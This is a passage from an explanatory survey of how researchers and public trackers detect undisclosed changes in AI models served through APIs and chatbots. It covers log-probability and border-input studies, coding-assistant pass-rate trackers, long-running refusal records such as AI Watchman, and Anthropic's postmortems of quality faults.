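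The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. The last column of the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate, calculated from each count on the assumption that changes are independent.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Rates that fit the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7–4.1 |
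| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.2–4.5 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0–5.1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4–1.5 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0–2.0 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0–2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0–37 |

Most of these ranges overlap, so the table can't support a ranking of providers. The clearest contrast is between OpenAI and the two hosts at the top. Even that contrast assumes the changes were independent, which is doubtful because three of the nine changes at Fireworks were on a single endpoint.

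A count of zero means only that no change on the monitored endpoints was large enough to trigger the rule. DeepSeek's zero is nearly worthless as evidence because it comes from about five weeks of monitoring one endpoint. OpenAI's is much better supported, but it doesn't apply to ChatGPT or to every OpenAI endpoint. Kirgis and colleagues saw the behaviour of GPT-5's chat endpoint change sharply between August and October 2025, midway through the same monitoring period. Either that endpoint was not among the 19 monitored or the rule missed the change.

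### Why open-weight models dominate the count

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the models in the sample were open-weight. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as the providers of closed models, the other seven providers accounted for about three-quarters of the monitoring time. If open-weight and closed models had changed at the same rate, about 27 of the 37 changes would then have been on open-weight models. The difference between 34 and 27 is probably real, though two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were fewer than 37 separate events.

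An open-weight model's behavior can change even though its published weights stay the same, because the company hosting it can change the software and hardware that run it. Nebius's endpoint for Hermes 4 405B, for example, had three suspected changes between August and October. The host may matter for closed models too. GPT-4o had a suspected change on Microsoft's Azure, while a dated version of it on OpenAI's own API had none from June to December. But the two endpoints may not have served the same version.

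The changes varied in importance. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back. On Crusoe's endpoint for DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely one. Each counts as one change in the table, and neither result shows whether users got better or worse answers.

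### What "suspected" means here

Only the providers know what caused these alarms, and they have said very little. In June and July 2025, the researchers wrote to some of them about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius both said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This statement makes the Nebius alarms more believable in general but doesn't confirm any particular one. The replies also don't cover changes that the test flagged later in the year.

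A "suspected change" is therefore a jump in the log probabilities too large to be ordinary fluctuation at that endpoint. Some of the 37 could still be false alarms, for instance if requests began going to a different group of servers already in use.

Even a certain detection would not show what caused the change. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested companies that resell access to other companies' models. They found that overriding settings could trigger their test even when the model had not changed, and that the effect varied from model to model. An alarm on an endpoint could similarly come from a new model, a new default instruction or a new retrieval tool.

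Chauvin's group describes its findings as evidence that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The evidence that the changes happened is stronger than the evidence that they were undisclosed. The paper doesn't describe checking the 37 dates against the providers' changelogs, so providers may have announced some of the changes.

The sample is also selective, because only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned log probabilities. The ten monitored providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so the study could not have detected the faults on Anthropic's servers that degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025. Chutes supplied 71 of the 189 endpoints. The overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year therefore depends heavily on a few hosts and is not an estimate for the market.

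Providers can also limit monitoring requests or treat them differently from ordinary ones. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller could send suspected test prompts to the genuine model.

### Daily checks of 53 endpoints

A monitor that uses border inputs doesn't need log probabilities, but it has to find those inputs first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* searched for them on 93 endpoints, using up to 5,000 one-token prompts on each. It found at least one on 53 endpoints and monitored those daily for 23 days. At these endpoints' average prices, hourly checks would cost 52 cents per endpoint per year.

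Eight of the 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The persistence rule requires four days of readings on each side of a change, so only changes in 16 of the 22 intervals between daily readings could count. Allowing for that, the rate is about 3.4 changes per endpoint per year, four times the rate in the log probability study. With only eight changes, any rate from 1.5 to 6.8 would fit the data.

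The difference in rates doesn't necessarily mean that providers changed their models more often in 2026. The border-input rule detects much smaller changes than the log probability rule, and the two samples contained different endpoints. A few model retirements could also have a large effect on the result over a period of only twenty-three days.

The one confirmed change was a model retirement. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. The monitor had flagged that endpoint independently. This is good evidence that the method works on a live service, but replacing the whole model is about the easiest change to detect, so this case can't confirm that the method catches small updates outside the laboratory.

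Two more of the eight changes, on the DeepSeek-V3-0324 endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, have a possible explanation. Together AI's changelog for 23 January lists a redirect of the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap. That is plausible, since hosts have similar reasons to retire an old model, but one company's changelog is weak evidence about what two others did. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

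The Hyperbolic result also shows that an absence of alarms can mean little. The log probability study had monitored eight of the company's endpoints a few months earlier and raised no alarms.

This sample had a different bias from the earlier one because the researchers could monitor only endpoints where they found a border input. They found one for some expensive models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for any of the four endpoints serving Google's Gemini models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found one on Anthropic's API but not on Amazon's, even after about 15,000 requests, so the study covers the model only on Anthropic's API.

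The researchers later searched a separate set of 131 endpoints, limited to those costing at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, and found border inputs on 78 percent of them. This suggests the method could cover far more endpoints than log probabilities can, at least among cheap models, but the researchers did not monitor this set over time. Chauvin has since written that the group is still monitoring many APIs and is building a website for live results.

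### Public trackers of coding assistants

Several public trackers now use a more expensive approach, closer to DailyBench's, in which they give a model or product real work and publish the score. Users can interpret these scores more easily than a shift in the first token, but the trackers need many more tests to detect a small change.

MarginLab's tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and reports how many it completes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker uses the product's own command-line program, so its score reflects the tools and system prompt that ordinary users get. It also records running time, token use and the number of tool calls, which can help explain a drop in the score.

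The tracker uses a 5 percent significance level. With one day's 50 tasks, a change must be about 14 percentage points to be significant. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be a little over 5 points for a week's 350 tasks and about 2.6 points for roughly a month's 1,400 tasks.

If the normal pass rate is about 50 percent and it falls by 5 points, a single day's score would cross the threshold only about one time in ten, a week's score about half the time, and a month's almost always. Daily scores are therefore useful for catching severe faults, but they can't reliably show whether Claude Code was slightly worse on a particular day. They would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, because 5 percent of days would cross the threshold by chance.

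The tracker could probably become more sensitive without running more tasks. Its threshold of 14 points is about what the textbook formula gives for 50 tasks that each have an even chance of success. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks every day, many of them will nearly always pass or nearly always fail, and these add little random variation. If 20 tasks always passed, 15 always failed and 15 had an even chance, the daily threshold would fall to about 7.6 points. Setting a lower threshold would first require measuring how much each task's result varies while the product is stable.

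An episode in January 2026 shows how hard these scores are to interpret. A user of the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over the past month. A member of the Claude Code team replied that the company had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th.

That fault can't easily account for the whole drop, so some of it must have had another cause, possibly chance. Three affected days would contribute 150 of the month's 1,400 results. To lower the monthly score by 4 points, the fault would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by about 37 points, which should have been obvious on the daily chart.

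In the same discussion, Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. This would make the daily score far more precise but require 30 to 60 times as many runs. MarginLab's developer estimated that the existing 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same API cost per run, Press's design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

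Press also suggested that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation. Other users replied that a tracker should measure this, because users are worse off if a product gives worse answers at busy times. Someone choosing a tool needs to know about this effect, but someone looking for a silent change needs to distinguish that change from the effect of server load, which a single run per day can't do.

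Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, describes a similar tracker that also covers OpenAI's coding assistant. It charts daily pass rates like share prices, with each bar running from yesterday's score to today's and a thin line marking a 90 percent confidence interval. This format makes random variation look like real change. Over 95 days and two products, about 19 of the 190 intervals would miss the true pass rate even if neither product changed. The day-to-day difference shown by each bar is also about 1.4 times as noisy as either score if the samples are the same size. A running average with a fixed baseline would be more informative.

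AI Stupid Level, another public tracker, uses a better kind of alarm rule. According to its page *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)*, it tests 22 models and uses CUSUM to look for lasting declines. But the page doesn't give the number of tasks behind each score or the alarm threshold, and the false-alarm rate depends on both.

The site's headline score could also hide a change. Half of it comes from a set of coding tests and a quarter each from reasoning and tool use, so a 4-point fall in reasoning would lower the total by only one point, and a 2-point gain in coding would cancel that. The coding tests also combine correctness with other qualities, including how the model handles refusals. The separate scores are therefore more useful for detecting silent changes.

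## Long-running records of what chatbots refuse and say

Trackers of coding assistants count completed tasks, but monitoring which subjects a model declines to discuss, and whether those subjects change, requires a long record of refusals. The best-documented such record comes from AI Watchman, the project that Metaxa helped to build. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's design and the results of its first summer.

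### How AI Watchman works

The team began with 401 research topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 subjects that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each of the 421 topics, they searched Wikipedia and kept up to ten relevant pages, which gave 3,121 different pages. Some pages serve more than one topic, so a complete round produces 3,774 results. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is unlikely to be caused by anything except the subject. The team used one saved revision of each page, so that later edits could not alter the test, and had every page translated into Chinese.

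Each probe consists of the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of one page. A model that complies repeats the page. In the summer of 2025, the system sent these probes to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek through their APIs, using both languages for DeepSeek. One round took about ten days, so the system started a new round every two weeks. Once a week it also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violent, sexual or hateful text.

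A program searches the replies for error codes and for phrases such as "I can't repeat" or "beyond my current scope". The researchers compiled these phrases by reading each model's first round of replies. A public website charts each category's refusal rate over time and links to the individual pages and replies.

On average, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the probes and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4 percent. The differences were much larger on some subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the probes on the Chinese sensitive topics, compared with 4.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.

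The site also imitates ChatGPT, which has no API. It counts a page as blocked if the moderation endpoint flags it or the GPT model refuses it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and GPT-5 from August, and the chart shows a steep fall in refusals exactly when they switched models. ChatGPT probably did become more willing to answer, but nobody tested its website, where answers can differ from the API's.

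Asking a model to recite an encyclopedia article is also unusual, especially when the median article has about 19,000 characters. A model that declines to copy the page on medical abortion might still answer an ordinary question about the topic.

### The rise on Israel

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase, and refusal rates on related topics stayed fairly stable.

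These percentages describe very few pages. No topic has more than ten, so rates of exactly 20 and 60 percent mean that this topic has either five or ten. If it has ten, the number of refused pages rose from two to six. Fisher's exact test, which treats the pages as independent, gives a 17 percent probability of a split at least this uneven if the eight refusals had fallen at random among the twenty results. If the topic has five pages, the number rose from one to three, and the probability is 52 percent.

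Because the same pages appear in both rounds, a test that compares each page with itself is more suitable. If four pages switched to refusal and none switched back, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent. None of these results meets the usual 5 percent standard.

The first of the two rounds was also incomplete, as the paper's counts for late summer show.

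| Model | Round in 2025 | Results | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 August | 2,650 | 95 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 August | 3,774 | 183 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 September | 3,774 | 194 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 29 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 29 August | 2,650 | 28 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2 September | 3,774 | 44 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.7% |

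Almost a third of GPT-4.1's results were missing on 18 August. Its 20 percent refusal rate might therefore be one refusal among five pages, compared with six among ten in September, and Fisher's test would then give a p-value of 0.28. Partial rounds can be misleading. DeepSeek's refusal rate nearly doubled in two weeks while its number of refusals fell, probably because the results that came back included a large share of the pages it always refuses. Comparing only the pages present in both rounds would remove this problem.

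GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent of the models. Over the summer it sometimes refused and sometimes answered 173 of the pages, compared with 62 for GPT-5 and 7 for DeepSeek in English. If responses to four pages changed together, that would be strong evidence of a change in DeepSeek but weaker evidence of one in GPT-4.1, which changes its answers much more often. With 421 topics on the chart, the topic with the largest jump will look striking even in a month when the model didn't change.

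The Israel result was a good reason to test those pages again, but Dai and colleagues report no repeat tests of them. They call the increase substantial. A year later, Metaxa and Engler wrote that the rate "may have substantially increased", which fits the evidence better.

### The rise on abortion

GPT-5 refused none of the ten pages in the abortion category until the round of 2 September, when it refused two (20 percent), "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Fisher's test gives a 47 percent probability of a difference this large arising by chance. GPT-5 also refused more pages overall, 44 in that round compared with 29 in mid-August, and the abortion pages account for only two of the 15 additional refusals. About a week later, GPT-4.1 refused three pages (30 percent) in the same category.

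This time the researchers repeated the probes, sending each of four pages another 100 times, apparently always to GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused "Abortion", one of the three pages behind its own rise, 88 times, and the other 12 times it avoided repeating the page without explicitly refusing. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements", which no regular round had recorded as refused, 75 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control.

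These repeats show that GPT-4.1's refusals in September were not flukes. Together with the earlier rounds, they also suggest that its behaviour had changed. "Abortion" was newly refused, meaning that earlier rounds had recorded an answer. If GPT-4.1 had been refusing it 88 percent of the time all summer, the chance of two consecutive earlier rounds recording an answer would have been only about 1 in 70.

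This argument may have a flaw. When GPT-4.1 responded that a text was too long, the regular rounds tried again with a shortened version, but the paper does not report whether the 100 repeats did the same. If they did not, some of the refusals in the repeats may have been responses about length that the regular rounds would not have counted.

Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion-related refusals probably did increase. This is reasonable for GPT-4.1, but the repeats provide no direct evidence about GPT-5, where the rise first appeared. GPT-5's refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Either a short-lived change by OpenAI or the chance refusal of two borderline pages in the same round would produce that pattern. Repeating each page 20 times on 2 September would probably have shown which explanation was right.

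Two of the rises coincided with political events that have been suggested as causes. The Texas legislature was debating a bill against abortion medication in the week of GPT-5's rise and passed it on 3 September, and ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news during the Israel rise. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection. The timing is weak evidence for one, because the team chose publicly controversial topics, and a rise on almost any of them would coincide with some news story.

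The models' own explanations are no better as evidence, because models often give doubtful reasons for refusing. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70 percent of its refusals, including one for the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet longer pages were copied out successfully more than 380 times. GPT-5 objected to "potentially dangerous procedural details" in the abortion pages, which sounds like a medical rule rather than a political one but may not be the actual reason.

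### When the measuring tool changes

A record can also show a change because the researchers altered their own method. From 15 August 2025, when a model refused a page because of its length, AI Watchman retried with only the first 19,000 characters and counted a refusal only if the second attempt failed too. In GPT-4.1's first round, before this change, 103 of the 166 refusals had cited length. If half of the retries had succeeded, the count would have dropped to about 115, and it would have looked on the chart as if OpenAI had relaxed its rules.

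This cannot easily explain the rise on Israel, because both of those rounds finished after the new rule took effect. If part of the 18 August round ran under the old rule, the earlier figure would be too high, making the rise look smaller than it was.

The phrase lists are a less obvious source of error. GPT-5 words its refusals differently from GPT-4.1, so the team had to write an almost entirely new list for it. If a model changed its wording between rounds, the program would miss the reworded refusals and wrongly report a fall in refusals.

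OpenAI has also been moving its models away from outright refusals towards safer partial answers. Dai and colleagues found GPT-5 offering summaries, leaving out passages, or stopping partway through a page and asking whether to continue. None of these replies counts as a refusal, so GPT-5's refusal rate may be lower partly because it declines requests less directly.

In February 2025, DeepSeek refused when the team asked it to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. By April it was replying with its own text, which described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", a change that would look like an improvement to anyone counting only refusals.

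The "repeat after me" probe allows a better measure because the correct reply is known in advance. A program could calculate how much of the page the model repeated. This would catch refusals, summaries and substituted texts without needing a new phrase list for every model.

### Twelve models before the 2024 election

Metaxa and Engler also cite *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", for a total of 12,606 prompts. Eight of the models had no web access. Perplexity's model did, and the researchers made the other three by connecting ordinary models to Google Search.

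The design's most useful feature is that it sorts questions into three sets. The campaign should not affect answers to the first set, such as what the Electoral College is, but might well affect answers to the second, such as who will win. The third set has 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, all unrelated to elections. If a model's answers about the Electoral College suddenly change, the likely cause is a change to the model or its safeguards, not the news. For a model without web access, the same is true even of questions about the campaign.

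To compare thousands of free-text answers, the researchers turned each one into numbers, as Stability Monitor does, and measured its distance from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. A lasting jump in these distances, which they call a step change, suggests that something was altered on the day of the jump.

They found three such dates: 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The step on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o. It occurred because the researchers had requested the model by its general name, which OpenAI redirected from the May version to the August version at that time. The two September steps have no known explanation.

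The step on 3 September is the strangest because it appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The researchers' example of the step also comes from a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should have stayed the same. According to a footnote, their program switched to a differently named Perplexity model that day. Cen and colleagues do not connect the two events, but if someone edited the program then, another edit could have affected the other models too. That edit would have to have left out Gemini, which showed no step. An unnoticed change in the researchers' setup still seems more likely than unannounced updates by both companies on the same day.

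The step on 24 September is more likely to be a real change. It appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about the campaign but not in its answers to the more timeless questions. The differences were mild. When predicting an exit poll on Kamala Harris, for instance, the model stopped mentioning "a net unfavorable rating" and referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". The next day, an answer that had previously only declined to predict also included a remark about how voters with different incomes tend to vote.

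To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and the models with web search often used those up restating the question. Their unfinished answers looked alike from day to day, which probably hid real changes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search. In October, GPT-4o with web search gave more unfinished answers, which alone may have created a step change.

The study cost $33,482, not counting $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. The team did not track refusal rates over time, but it published all the answers, so anyone can count the refusals day by day.

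### Records still running in 2026

SpeechMap is an open project that asks models to write contentious texts and records how often they comply. Early on, it covered nearly 500 themes, from satire to arguments for banning particular religions, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Its reports tend to follow new model releases and have no fixed schedule, so an undisclosed change to an older model could go unnoticed.

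SpeechMap has documented one change with a known cause. After it published low scores for Grok 4 Fast, someone at xAI asked for a new test. The company had changed the system prompt, according to SpeechMap, and the scores rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent with reasoning on and from 77.9 to 97.9 percent with reasoning off. A provider can evidently remove most of a model's refusals without retraining it or changing its name, and could presumably add refusals the same way.

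SpeechMap's *xAI loses top spot on lab leaderboard to Mistral AI* reports that a later model, Grok 4.20, scored 98.2 percent with reasoning and 62.6 percent without. A monitor that doesn't record whether reasoning is on could mistake a change in the default setting for a new policy on speech. The same post announces a new judge, the model that classifies the replies, and analyses how the change affects scores. Such an analysis is the right way to handle a change of judge. If both judges rate the same stored replies, any difference between their ratings comes from the judges.

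NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. It ran these tests monthly in 2025 and quarterly by 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) describes a May 2026 test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online. In the January round, the chatbots had repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time.

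Its best-known result compares August 2024 with August 2025. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, and NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average "fail rate" had doubled. Over the same year, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, as beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) records. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false replies rose much less, from 26 to 35 percent. NewsGuard's monthly reports count refusals as failures too, and by that definition the fail rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. Whether the chatbots became less reliable therefore depends on how one counts refusals. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had changed their chatbots to answer more prompts and to search the web.

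NewsGuard also chooses new claims for each round, which makes short-term comparisons difficult. The fail rate was 40 percent in June 2025 and 25 percent in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots may have improved, or July's claims may have been easier. NewsGuard attributed June's result partly to breaking news events, in which false stories spread before reliable reports were available.

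### Designing a more reliable record

AI Watchman's main weakness is that it normally sends each probe only once per round, but repeating every probe would be expensive. One round costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds on all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and repeating every probe 100 times would raise that to more than a million dollars.

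A monitor does not have to run every probe many times each week, though. A single GPT-5 probe costs about 5 cents, so on the day a topic's refusal rate jumped, the system could automatically send ten suspicious pages 20 times each for about $10. It would also need repeated results from before the jump for comparison. Running the whole collection 20 times at the start would provide these, and would cost about $1,100 for GPT-4.1 and $3,000 to $4,200 for GPT-5. After that, single rounds would be enough until something changed.

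The follow-up should include control topics, some of them closely related to the suspicious one. The "Skilled worker" page showed that GPT-4.1 had not begun refusing everything, but not whether it had become stricter about abortion specifically or about medical procedures in general. Pages on other operations and medicines would have helped to distinguish the two.

Keeping the inputs fixed makes old and new results comparable, which is why Cen and colleagues kept asking about Joe Biden after he left the race. But Wikipedia pages saved in 2025 contain nothing about the controversies of 2026. A monitor can add new pages as a separate set with its own baseline and leave them out of the old set's average.

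The monitor should save full replies, like whole web pages, so that researchers who later find that their list lacks a phrase can rescore the archive. It should also store the exact text it sent, the model's settings and the version of the monitoring program.

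## Finding the cause: rival explanations and companies' own accounts

A monitoring record can show that a feature worked on Friday and failed on Monday, but not that the company decided to remove it. The monitor's script may have broken, the site may have blocked the account, or a faulty server may be handling some of the requests. Each of these causes would produce different results elsewhere, so a few extra observations can usually rule some of them out.

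| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Script fault | The control action fails too, or a person succeeds by hand in the same account |
| Blocked account | A second account on the same plan succeeds, while the first also fails at unrelated tasks or gets a warning |
| Outage | All accounts fail together and recover within hours, often with a notice on the status page |
| Staged release | Some accounts change before others, and the share grows until all have changed |
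| A/B test | Some accounts differ from the rest, each behaves the same from day to day, and the share does not grow |
| Regional or subscription limit | Results split cleanly by country or by plan |
| Changed search results | The answer changes with web search on but not with it off |
| Infrastructure fault | Immediate repeats on one account give a mixture of good and bad results |
| Deliberate policy | The same request fails on every repeat and every account while similar requests succeed, and the changelog or the company confirms a rule |

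None of these observations is conclusive. A status page, for example, can miss a fault that affects only some customers. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a 27 October notice, warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. Three days later, OpenAI's *Elevated errors with search in Dots* reported search problems in only some parts of ChatGPT, so a search probe in another part could have passed throughout.

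A second account helps only if it gets the same product, which a matching model name doesn't guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that from 6 August, Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name.

Asking the company takes little effort but often doesn't reveal the cause. xAI never explained why Grokipedia had stopped reviewing edits, and the API hosts that answered Chauvin's group would not share details.

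### One account on a Monday

Suppose the red-circle check described earlier fails at nine on a Monday morning, when the chatbot returns the picture with the circle still red. Both controls pass, so the site has not blocked the account outright. The monitor repeats the edit in a new conversation and gets the same result. A person then tries the edit by hand and it fails again, which makes a script fault very unlikely. Search results can't be the cause either, because the task doesn't use them.

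The next step is to try a second account on the same plan in the same country. If that account fails too, the cause could be an outage, a limit on that plan or country, a policy, or a fault on many servers. Tests on a different plan and from a different country would reveal a plan or country limit, and an outage will probably be over by Tuesday.

If the second account succeeds, a general outage or a rule for all users is unlikely. The monitor should then repeat the edit perhaps 20 times on each account during the day. If the first account fails 7 times and the second 5 times, the best explanation is a server fault. If the first fails every time and the second never does, the company is probably treating the two accounts differently, through a staged release, an A/B test or a restriction on the first account.

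Separating a staged release from an A/B test takes more accounts and more time. With ten accounts, a release that reaches 10, then 50, then 100 percent of users would change about one account, then five, then all ten. An A/B test on 10 percent of users would change about one account for as long as the test ran. Small tests are easy to miss. A test that covers 5 percent of users has only a 10 percent chance of including at least one of two accounts, and a 40 percent chance of including at least one of ten.

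A difference between free and paid plans can also have more than one explanation. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* describes how free users of Grok's image and video generator lost most of their access within 48 hours, while paying users got tighter quotas. Users argued over whether this was a glitch caused by heavy demand or a way to sell subscriptions. The difference between plans fits both explanations, because a company short of computing power would probably also cut free use first. Checking whether the old quotas came back when demand fell would have given better evidence.

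By Monday evening, the monitor can record that editing fails on one account and works on another, and that the cause is unknown. It should not yet report that the company has removed the feature.

### Faults that took companies weeks to find

When a company later explains what happened, researchers can check what an outside monitor would have seen. The most detailed explanation is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which is about faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

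The first fault began on 5 August. It sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents, and at first affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious errors in code.

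The third fault also dates from late August and affected how the software picked the next token. In 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and produced different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

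Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. Its benchmarks had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

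An outside monitor would have had trouble detecting the first fault too. If misrouting had cut the pass rate on affected requests from 90 to 60 percent, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.24 points in early August and by 4.8 points in the worst hour. MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code, which runs 50 tasks a day, needs a fall of about 14 points to detect a change.

Users collectively send far more requests than any monitor. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, someone sending 45 independent requests would have a 30 percent chance of this. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users were affected much more than others. A monitor should therefore repeat a failed probe in a new conversation, because a repeat in the old one could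 fail on the same server and make a scattered fault look like a permanent change.

The other two faults would have been easier for a monitor to catch. A program can search English answers for Thai or Chinese characters with very little computation, and Anthropic later added such a test to its release process. Repeating one prompt at temperature zero could have shown the most probable token going missing, although that bug appeared only under certain server conditions. Comparing answers from different access routes would have helped to locate the character fault, which affected Anthropic's own API but not Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

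Anthropic's public notices were less reliable than its final account. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which the company described the first fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and listed two issues as resolved. But *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) shows that on 12 September the company added that the second issue also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident five days later. A monitor should therefore keep testing after a company reports a fix.

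Anthropic responded by replacing the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and developing more sensitive tests. It also promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers, an internal counterpart to outside monitoring. The case supports continuous testing, but users noticed the problem first, and their examples helped engineers isolate the faults.

The most comparable account from 2026 is Anthropic's explanation of three changes to Claude Code in March and April. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests had missed the bug that discarded the model's reasoning after an idle hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the product displayed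 the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic reports that finding the cause took more than a week.

Most outside monitors would have missed this bug as well, because they start every probe in a new conversation. Catching it would have taken a probe that gives Claude Code a task, waits more than an hour, and then asks it to continue, as users often did after a break. Users also reported that their usage allowance was running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, since discarding the reasoning also stopped the software from reusing stored text, which made each request use more of the allowance.

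The 100-word limit on final responses would have been hard to detect for a different reason. In the four days it lasted, MarginLab's tracker would run 200 tasks, enough to detect a fall of about 7 points but not the 3 percent fall that Anthropic eventually measured. Anthropic itself had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing a decline. It found one only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

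Complaints can reveal a problem without showing when it happened. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had restored the old reasoning setting and released a fix for the memory bug, but had not yet introduced the word limit. Someone who started testing because of that article would have had only two healthy days as a baseline. A tracker already running in February could have provided a better baseline, even if it needed weeks to confirm the decline.

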